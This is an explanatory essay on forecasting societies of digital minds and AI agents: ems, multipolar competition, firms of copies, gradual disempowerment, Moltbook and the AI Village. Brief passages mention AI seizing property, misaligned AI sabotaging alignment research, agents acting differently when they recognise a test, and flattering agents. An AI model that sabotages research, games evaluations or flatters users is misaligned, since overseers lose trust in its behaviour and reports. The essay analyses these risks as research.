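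In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that many habits that look like distractions are useful. Breaks make even motivated people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love can help maintain relationships. Competition would therefore adapt these habits instead of removing them. This defence works better for long-lived ems than for spurs, since a copy that lasts an hour has little use for love or rest. At any moment most ems would be spurs, so the typical em could be less human than the typical original.

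### How uncertainty builds up over many steps

A forecast with many steps can be unlikely even if every step is probable. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 20 steps, it is 12%. Hanson puts the odds that his whole forecast is accurate at less than one in a thousand.

A forecast can still be useful if some of it is wrong, so it also matters how many predictions fail together. The table shows three ways ten predictions could be connected. In the chain, each prediction has a 90% chance of being right if the one before it is right, and is wrong otherwise.

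| How the predictions are connected | Chance that all ten are right | Average number right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 9 |
| Chain | 35% | 5.9 |
| All depend on one premise with a 90% chance | 90% | 9 |

Many of the book's predictions share premises, although its sections, according to the *Introduction*, only rarely depend much on earlier ones. That may be true of the explanations, but the predictions about wages, clans and spurs all depend on cheap copying, and the typical em speed depends on the economy's growth rate. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, an em could keep one profession for life at about a hundred times human speed.

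Caplan and Hanson roughly tested this dependence. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan examined five random pages from half of the book and judged them about 80% wrong. Hanson counted again in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and found that Caplan had rejected 12 of 19 predictions, or 63%. Six of those 12 rejections came from the belief that ems would be docile, which shows that one disputed premise can overturn many predictions at once. Nobody can check the predictions against a real em society, so these figures measure disagreement rather than accuracy.

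Hanson expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. If it were useless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply that the assumptions have about a one-in-three chance of being true.

Small risks also build up over time. Hanson hopes that ems will respect people's property because both rely on the same legal and financial institutions. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing that property, the risk would reach about 40% in one human year. This is correct for 100 independent generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%). But the generations might not be independent, because institutions that survive the first few may be unusually stable. Hanson replies that he meant this as a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

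### What applies to AI that is not copied from people

Ordinary AI has advanced much faster than Hanson assumed. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson reported that experienced AI researchers typically thought their field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The book therefore assumes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

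Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) said that the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book were about how hard it is to understand human-level intelligence. Hanson may have been right about the difficulty but wrong about its consequence, because developers have trained very capable language models without understanding in detail how they work.

Emulation is much further behind. It requires powerful computers, detailed brain scans and a model of how each type of brain cell behaves. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone also does not show how each cell responds to signals.

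Hanson has defended studying ems even if they are not the most likely future. According to aleph.se's *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, he argues that perhaps 100 times as many people study ordinary AI, although it is probably not 100 times as likely to come first. That comparison is harder to defend now. In the book, he asks readers to think of ems as their descendants, and he seems to have extended this idea to ordinary AI. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists an August 2023 interview titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers".

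Hanson's predictions that depend only on copying carry over best from emulations to AI agents. Competition can push the price of an AI system's work down towards its running cost, although the money goes to its owner. A few originals can dominate, because training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap. Short-lived copies also make sense, but for a different reason than with emulations. AI agents do not need sleep, but they use more hardware as the text they work with grows, so starting a fresh copy for each task can save money.

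In a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the superorganism argument to intelligent software in general. Developers might not need to find a mind that accepts deletion, because they could train one to. Loyalty among copies is less certain, since not every model that Laustsen and colleagues tested was influenced more by its own copies than by other models. Forecasters would have to test whether copies of a given model form anything like a clan.

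Hanson's predictions about working hours, marriage, religion and retirement do not apply to language models, because he based them on evidence about people. A language model may imitate human habits it learned from text, but it does not need them for the reasons people do, and its developers can train it to behave differently.

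## Comparing other scenarios of societies dominated by digital minds

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computers, whether an emulation or an AI system. The term does not imply consciousness. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined a society of such minds, assuming that they would be cheap to copy and that human nature would stay the same. Other writers make different assumptions and so describe different societies.

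### Competition that nobody can stop

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom asks what happens if digital minds can copy and alter themselves and nobody controls the result. Leisure, art and friendship take time and resources, so minds that give up these activities can make more copies of themselves and gradually replace those that don't.

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes for a society of digital minds. In one, the minds might work constantly and enjoy nothing. In the other, they might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, because this is cheaper than doing it themselves, until nothing in the system is conscious. The economy could then keep growing with nobody to benefit from it.

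Suppose half of all wealth belongs to minds that reinvest everything and grow richer by 20% a year. The other half belongs to minds that spend a tenth of their returns on enjoyment, so their wealth grows by 18% a year. After 100 years the minds that spend on enjoyment own 16% of all wealth, and after 300 years 0.6%, though they are still far richer than when they started. Competition eliminates them only if they need something scarce, such as land or energy, whose price rises with total wealth.

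A mind that refuses to compete changes little, because others take its place. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could stop the process. Bostrom (2006) argues in *What is a singleton?* that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers perhaps cannot, but adds that a singleton could also be bad or neutral.

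*Superintelligence* (2014), also by Bostrom, examines *multipolar* outcomes, in which several powers have advanced AI and none controls the rest. It compares human workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people could live on their capital. Most digital minds, however, would earn only enough to keep running, as in Hanson's scenario.

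Competition might not remove enjoyment, however. Hanson argued that emulations would still love and rest because doing so helps minds work, and useful habits survive. Bostrom considers a similar argument, that art and humour survive because they display ability, but replies that digital minds may find ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources. A mind could also reinvest everything for 100 years and enjoy the proceeds afterwards. In the example above, it would not fall behind in the meantime. Competition would then favour patience rather than joylessness, provided that minds keep their aims through a century of copying and alteration.

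The claim that only a singleton can help is close to true by definition, since the term covers almost any arrangement able to stop the competition. *Superintelligence* applies it to a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or even a set of global norms that includes effective means of enforcement. A treaty on copying would also count if a few large powers enforced it. A forecaster learns more by asking how many powers would have to agree and whether they could detect cheating.

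### Firms made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focuses more on what competition would do to companies. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he argues that most people imagine human-level AI as a very smart assistant and overlook the advantages AI systems have as a group. A company can copy its best AI worker, merge what different copies have learned, or *distil* a model by training another model on its outputs.

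Copying managers could change how large an organisation can grow. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, and each layer of management carries out 90% of what the layer above intends. A company of 1,000 workers has about three layers, so 73% of the leader's intentions reach the workers. A company of a million has about six, so only 53% do. If the managers are copies of the leader and each layer carries out 99%, then 94% reach the workers in the larger company. Companies that now become unwieldy as they grow might then keep growing.

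Shared learning also weakens Hanson's objection that superorganisms would waste what their copies had learned. AI developers can train a new model on the records of thousands of copies, so what a short-lived copy learns need not be lost when that copy ends.

But copies make the same mistakes, so if the copied leader misjudges a market, every department is likely to misjudge it too. Large firms of copies may therefore be efficient in familiar conditions but fragile when conditions change. Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

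Companies may also automate in an unexpected order, replacing managers before some manual workers. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. AI then replaces managers, while human boards remain at the top and people still do some of the physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. Counting lost jobs would miss much of this change, because companies could still employ many people after humans had stopped running them.

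### Economies of delegated agents

Agents can also work for many different owners and trade with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev et al., 2025) classifies such economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how *permeable* their boundaries are, meaning how easily transactions and shocks pass between them and the human economy.

*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that, without deliberate planning, an agent economy will emerge spontaneously and be highly permeable, with agents taking part in existing markets. Anthropic's Project Deal was a small designed economy that was also permeable, because its agents traded employees' real belongings. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace was not permeable, because nothing its agents bought existed outside the simulation.

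Researchers can experiment with a closed economy of artificial agents without letting a crash spread to people's savings. But a closed economy is less useful, because agents create value for people only when something crosses its boundary, so owners will have a reason to open it. The 2010 flash crash shows how quickly trouble can spread when the boundary is permeable, although the damage was mostly temporary.

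An economy of agents might also have general ability that none of its members has. Suppose 30 agents are each good at a different 3% of office tasks, so that together they cover 90%. A job that needs ten of them in turn succeeds only if every step and handover works. If each step, including its handover, works 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The economy could thus become able to do most office jobs because the connections between agents improved, even if no agent learned anything new.

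A forecaster would have to measure this by giving whole jobs to the network and counting how many it completes, because tests of individual agents would not reveal it. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody notices or repairs them, so a network that checks its own work could do better.

### Institutions that no longer depend on people

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Companies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to take part in them, and that need weakens as AI replaces people in each role.

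- *Economy.* People influence companies through their work and their spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall and companies pay more attention to other customers. Companies also hand decisions to AI, because waiting for human approval puts them at a disadvantage.
- *Culture.* AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit psychological weaknesses. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work tended to lose out to others. This check disappears when nobody depends on human work.
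- *State.* Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. One that taxes AI companies and runs on AI administrators can ignore citizens more safely. It might remain efficient while people lost any real say in it.

Each change makes the others more likely. For example, rich AI companies can influence laws and public opinion in ways that speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be irreversible.

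The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages will disappear but points out that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments can tax them. Human owners would also pay for most culture, so they could shape what AI systems produce. On this view, power becomes concentrated in a few people instead of leaving humanity altogether.

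*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that owning capital would not be enough to keep humans in power. During the industrial revolution, landowners kept their land, but industrialists earned much higher returns on factories and soon overtook them. If humans' assets grow by 20% a year while total wealth grows by 30%, their share of wealth falls to 45% of its original level after ten years and 9% after 30, even though their assets grow more than 200-fold over those 30 years. They would be extremely rich but have little influence, so a forecast that was right about their living standards could still be wrong about their power.

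Owning a slice of every company would keep people's share of wealth constant, but only if outsiders can buy the assets that make up the new wealth and the courts still protect people's property. The political part of the argument matters more than the economic part because this protection depends on the state.

The reply is stronger here. The argument is that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would be unlikely to lose power if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they wanted, because they would see the danger coming and be few enough to negotiate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend).

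The scenario is most distinctive if AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. According to the reply, this state is unlikely to last, because slightly misaligned systems might help researchers correct the remaining faults, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work. AI could therefore move towards either full alignment or severe misalignment. But the reply also describes how the state might persist. With around 20 leading developers and hundreds of companies adapting their models, users might prefer flattering agents to truthful ones, and businesses that refused to use the flattering ones might lose business to competitors.

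Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each loss of influence cause further losses, but not feedback that resists it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. If each percentage point of influence lost in one year causes the loss of another 1.1 points in the next, the losses grow every year. If resistance wins back 0.3 of those 1.1 points, each point lost causes a net loss of only 0.8 points the next year, and the total levels off at five times the initial loss. A fairly small amount of resistance can therefore determine whether the losses keep growing or level off.

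People's expectations of powerful AI could change society abruptly before the technology itself does, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail because customers withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such a change a *social singularity*. This possibility makes a smooth decline less likely, but a forecaster still can't infer from it what would happen instead, since conflict could restrain AI or push rival countries to adopt it faster.

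### What experts expect

Most of these scenarios do not depend on whether digital minds are conscious, but surveys have mainly asked about that narrower question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) defined digital minds as capable of subjective experience and asked respondents to count only those with at least roughly a typical human's *welfare capacity*, the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally.

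Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 specialists in AI research or policy; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; seven professional forecasters; and four people who reported no specific expertise. They found respondents through research groups, academic networks, AI organisations, professional contacts and published work on the subject. Most respondents had some ties to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism or AI safety, and Caviola and Saad warn that this may have raised the estimates.

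The median respondent thought digital minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle and 73% likely to be created at some point. The median probabilities by date were:

| Created by the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

These probabilities allow for the chance that a catastrophe or regulation prevents digital minds. For 2040, the median was about 50% among digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the overall median clearly depends on who is invited to take part.

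Caviola and Saad asked how long after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would equal that of a given number of people. The median answers were one year for 1,000 people, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. These figures don't measure the number of digital minds, because one mind with a large capacity could count as many people. A few respondents expected much slower growth, and among those who thought a trillion would ever be reached, the mean was almost 500 years.

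A forecaster also cannot add these delays to the dates in the table, because respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. If that happens, digital minds are probably fairly easy to make, and plenty of hardware will be ready to run copies. Growth could be much slower if the first one arrives in 2090 after decades of difficulty.

Computing power provides a rough check on the median answer. One respondent assumed that each mind needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a trillion minds would need about 10²⁷, or about 30,000 times the capacity of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 11 years, even without more efficient software. The median answer is therefore possible if recent trends continue, but only if spending on chips keeps rising far beyond its present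 share of the economy.

A larger survey suggests that the 2050 date does not just reflect how Caviola and Saad chose their respondents. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers members of the American public and AI researchers (582 researchers, according to *AI and Consciousness*). Caviola and Saad report that the median estimate in both groups was a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. However, that survey did not require the AI to have human-level welfare capacity, so its respondents were predicting something easier to achieve.

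A later survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) was mainly about consciousness in infants but included a question about which groups have some conscious members. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that, of 247 respondents recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025, 6% selected current AI systems and 39% selected future ones. Respondents had no option to say they were unsure and were not asked for dates or probabilities, so the 39% does not show that experts have become more sceptical since Caviola and Saad's survey.

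### Signs to watch for

The scenarios can overlap. For example, firms of copies could trade in an open agent economy while governments gradually stopped depending on citizens. The table lists observations that would make each scenario seem more or less likely.

| Scenario | Key assumption | Predicted aggregate outcome | Early sign for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked multipolar competition | Minds that give up what people value can expand faster, and no agreement stops them | Enjoyment, and perhaps consciousness, becomes rare | For: AI-run organisations that drop everything without a competitive use keep gaining market share |
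| Singleton | One power, or an enforced agreement, can control all the others | Competition stops; the result depends on the singleton's aims | For: rival states accept inspections that reliably detect secret AI development |
| Firms of copies | Copies share knowledge and carry out instructions more faithfully than human managers | Fewer and much larger companies | Against: automated companies still become less efficient as they grow |
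| Open agent economy | Agents join existing markets without a designed boundary | More trade, but faster spread of crashes | For: failures among agents repeatedly disrupt human markets |
| General ability from linked agents | Agents can find one another and hand over work reliably | The network can do most jobs although no single agent can | For: networks complete far more whole jobs while their members' individual scores stay flat |
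| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions serve people only while they depend on them, and resistance is weak | People lose influence, even if they become richer | Against: voters still win costly concessions after most tax revenue comes from AI |
| Concentration of power | AI obeys its owners, and property rights survive | A few people control most wealth and decisions | For: AI profits go to a shrinking group of owners who keep control of their systems |
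| Rapid growth of conscious digital minds | Conscious AI is possible, and copying it is cheap | Digital minds' combined welfare capacity exceeds humanity's within years | Against: well-supported theories of consciousness rule out the kinds of computer that run AI |

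## Testing a forecast against real agent populations

Nobody can check a scenario for 2100 yet, but anyone with access to today's agents can test a forecast about them by running them.

### Setting up the test

The forecaster starts by writing down the prediction, the date, the model version, the prompt and an exact definition of the outcome. For example, "at least 95% of 200 agents will hold the same label after 20 rounds" leaves little room for dispute about whether the prediction was right, whereas "the agents will agree" is too vague.

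As with the Austrian economy, the forecast needs to be tested on data the forecaster has not used. It is best to set aside whole runs, because agents in the same run influence one another, and knowing how half of them behaved reveals a good deal about the other half. Setting aside a whole condition, such as a larger group or a new topic, makes the test harder and usually more useful.

A forecast also has to beat a simple baseline, such as the assumption that nothing will change, the average of earlier runs, or a model in which agents choose at random. A small improvement is not necessarily a poor result, because even valuable information improves the score only slightly when an outcome is mostly luck. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for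 sports and 6% for film takings. In sports, however, adding the teams' past results to a model based only on which team was playing at home had produced an improvement just twice as large as the markets' further gain.

### Separating error from chance

Repeating identical runs shows how much of the outcome is luck. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that a group will reach consensus, and six of ten runs do. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for consensus and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and this forecast gets

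[6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 4 × (0.8 − 0)²]/10 = 0.28.

Someone who knew the results, but had to give the same probability for every run, would choose 60% and get

[6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 4 × (0.6 − 0)²]/10 = 0.24.

Most of the error therefore comes from different outcomes in runs with the same setup, and only 0.04 comes from saying 80% instead of 60%. Even so, a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

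Ten runs are too few to prove the forecaster wrong. If the true probability were 80%, six or fewer successes in ten runs would still occur about 12% of the time, whereas 60 or fewer in 100 would almost never occur. El and colleagues ran each community four times, which can show that outcomes vary, but estimating the probability for one community takes many more runs.

If the outcome is a number, the forecaster should score the whole forecast distribution. The *continuous ranked probability score* does this by averaging, over every possible value, the Brier score of the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below that value. The thousand copies always become unanimous, on either label with equal probability, so a forecast that exactly 50% will hold label A scores 0.5 in every run. A forecast that gives equal probabilities to 0% and 100% scores 0.25, which is the best possible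 average score.

### Songs that became hits in only some worlds

The Music Lab experiment is the best-known measurement of such chance in a human population. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, and ran the experiment twice, with different page layouts.

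Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of participants. The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. If a song gets 2% of downloads in two worlds and 8% in a third, the three differences are 0, 6 and 6 percentage points, so its unpredictability is 4 percentage points.

Averaged over all songs, the differences between these worlds were larger than those between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The differences between worlds grew further when the page listed songs by popularity. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, so even a perfect survey of musical taste could not have identified the hits.

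In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that a few songs would dominate, but not which ones.

*Leading the Herd astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a follow-up with 12,207 participants that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But Hashemi and colleagues note that the most appealing songs eventually recovered, so quality also limits the effect of chance.

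### Running the same history again

Salganik and colleagues needed thousands of people because nobody could take part twice without remembering the first time. With artificial agents, an operator can restore every agent to its starting state and repeat the run as often as the budget allows. If the software gives repeatable results, the operator can also replay a run with one early choice changed and see what difference it makes.

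Hashemi and colleagues modelled their song experiment on Music Lab. For each language model, they ran one world without recommendation counts and 16 with them. Agents that saw no counts produced nearly the same ranking each time, but the rankings diverged across the worlds with counts. Models that do not reason before answering were on average more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab, while reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people. The comparison is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music.

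In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. This did not happen consistently in the agents' worlds, so a forecaster who expected a lucky early lead to fade, as it tends to among people, would often have been wrong about agents.

When songs were listed in order of popularity, however, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of the remaining 690 better than the songs' appeal did, for all 13 models. Forecasters can therefore give a wide distribution before a run starts and narrow it after the first choices.

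### What happened on Moltbook

Nobody can reset a population that is already in use. Researchers have closely studied one such population on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People were meant only to watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reports that the agents wrote 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments within three weeks of the launch.

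*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of the 15,083 accounts that posted or commented in the first 12 days did so exactly once. The median account was active for about two and a half minutes. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. When one agent commented on another's posts, the second agent commented on the first's posts only about 1% of the time.

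Some of these figures depend on which data the researchers collected. Price and colleagues had 20,040 posts, whereas *The Moltbook Files* (2026) covers about 232,000 from the first 12 days. Missing posts make accounts look less active than they were, so the median of two and a half minutes is probably too low. The 1% figure also leaves out replies to comments. But Li, Ma and colleagues included those replies in their study of 122,438 posts. They also found that responses between two agents seldom went both ways, so this result seems more reliable.

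On Moltbook, as on human social networks, a few accounts attracted most of the attention, although the inequality was more extreme. Its conversations were much less like human ones. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes many agents reacting to the same thing in parallel, and posts that drew little response, rather than sustained discussion. A forecast based on human social media would have been roughly right about the distribution of attention but greatly overestimated the amount of conversation.

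### Whether the agents influenced one another

Agents that talk about the same things have not necessarily influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested for influence in two ways, each with a random baseline.

They first checked whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive blocks of, for example, ten, and measured whether the next block was more similar to the agent's high-scoring posts than to its low-scoring ones. As a baseline, they repeated the measurement with the scores shuffled within each block. The real and shuffled scores gave almost identical results, so votes had no detectable effect on what agents wrote next.

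In the second test, after an agent commented on a post, its own posts became no more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day. Both tests measure only the content and wording of posts, so they could miss other kinds of influence, such as an agent installing a tool that another recommended.

This seems to contradict the laboratory experiments, in which agents readily followed one another. The difference may be due to the laboratory prompts, which listed the other agents' choices and asked for a decision straight away. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* attributes what Moltbook agents wrote largely to the text in front of them, including their instructions and the files describing their identity. An agent that does not see its earlier scores cannot learn from them. A forecaster therefore needs to find out what deployed agents read before applying a response function from the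 laboratory.

It is also hard to tell from live data why some agents became popular. Price and colleagues found that the first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter. Early popularity may have attracted more votes, as in Music Lab, but the early agents also had more time to collect them and may have had more skilled owners.

A controlled copy of the site can separate some of these causes. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents browsed a 48-item feed modelled on Moltbook. The experimenters controlled which likes were visible and where each item appeared. They concluded that the order of the feed determines which items agents consider. Someone forecasting such a platform therefore needs to know its ranking rule as well as its agents.

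### How much people directed the agents

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility towards humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) investigated who was behind these posts. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 agents per account. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

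Most of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. Li reasoned that regular posting suggests an agent acting by itself, while irregular posting suggests a person prompting it. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

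A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% were irregular, compared with 37% overall. This fits the idea that the owners of irregular accounts were more closely involved.

The 15.3% probably understates how many agents acted by themselves. If an agent wakes every four hours but decides at random to post on only half of its visits, its score is √0.5, or about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group. The shutdown can also raise an agent's score. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.0 unless the calculation left out the gap. The method can also overstate the number, because an owner can dictate what an agent says without changing its schedule.

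Li traced six widely reported phenomena on Moltbook, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share of activity fell to 0.5%. A forecast of Moltbook therefore had to account for the agents' roughly 17,000 owners and the platform's rules, as well as the agents themselves.

### What the AI Village adds

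The AI Village is much smaller but has run for longer. The research project AI Digest started it with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich (2026) reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that a little over a year later the village had 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents run on models from several companies, and each has its own computer and memory file. They share a group chat and work for one to three weeks at a time on a goal such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty.

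Memory causes many of the agents' problems. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to record, and when its memory file gets too long, it replaces the file with a summary. These summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop doubts, so an agent may later treat a guess as an established fact and pass it on to others. If each new summary had a 90% chance of keeping a particular warning, the warning would more likely than not be gone after seven summaries.

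The agents also write guides and histories that hardly any of them read, and then relearn the same lessons. This continued even after they could search the Village's records. A forecast would have been too optimistic if it assumed that useful information spreads once an agent writes it down.

The number of agents in the Village, their working hours and their goals have all changed, so nobody can be sure what caused a change in behaviour. The Village is more useful for discovering what a forecast has left out than for measuring the forecast's accuracy.

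### Why laboratory predictions may fail outside

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent society needs agents that pursue their own or their users' aims, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population that interacts over time. It argues that no existing system fully has all of these. Laboratory populations often consist of near-identical agents with a common goal and few options. For example, the experiments on conventions mostly gave agents only two words to choose from.

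Agents in ordinary use differ from these populations in several ways that can change a response function:

- *Tools.* An agent that can send money, run code or search the web can affect others in ways that a choice between two labels does not measure.
- *Memory.* Copies that start out identical accumulate different records, and may lose or distort them, as in the AI Village.
- *Owners' instructions.* One owner may tell an agent to win arguments while another tells the same model to be agreeable.
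- *Mixed models.* Agents can behave differently among other models than among their own copies, as some did in Emergence AI's mixed town.

Agents may also act differently when they recognise they are being tested, so good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence that they will behave well in ordinary use.

A forecaster can look for the cause of a failure by adding these features to a laboratory population one at a time. If the forecast holds until the agents get long memories, for instance, memory is the next thing to measure. Some features may matter only in combination, so it also helps to predict the behaviour of a small group in ordinary use before trying to predict that of the whole population.

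### The record of long-range AI forecasts

Researchers can score old forecasts whose dates have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) did this for forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

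AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 was also far too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and also found that people had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters underestimating it most. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. These forecasts may have been easier because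 they were made only a year ahead.

Many of the errors Todd describes also share a cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and many of Todd's own forecasts assumed a pace between the old and the new. Those forecasts are therefore not independent tests of forecasting skill.

This record gives little evidence of how well people can forecast the social behaviour of agents, because most of the questions concerned test scores, abilities and revenue, not whether agents would cooperate, form conventions or weaken institutions. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, but anyone who assumed that nothing would change would also have been right.

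Moving every forecast earlier would not be a safe way to correct for past errors, because abilities can arrive sooner than expected while their social effects arrive later. An analysis published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

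Someone with a scenario for 2050 can still say what it implies for the next two years, attach probabilities and let others score them. Accurate predictions would support the scenario only to the extent that rival scenarios had predicted something else.
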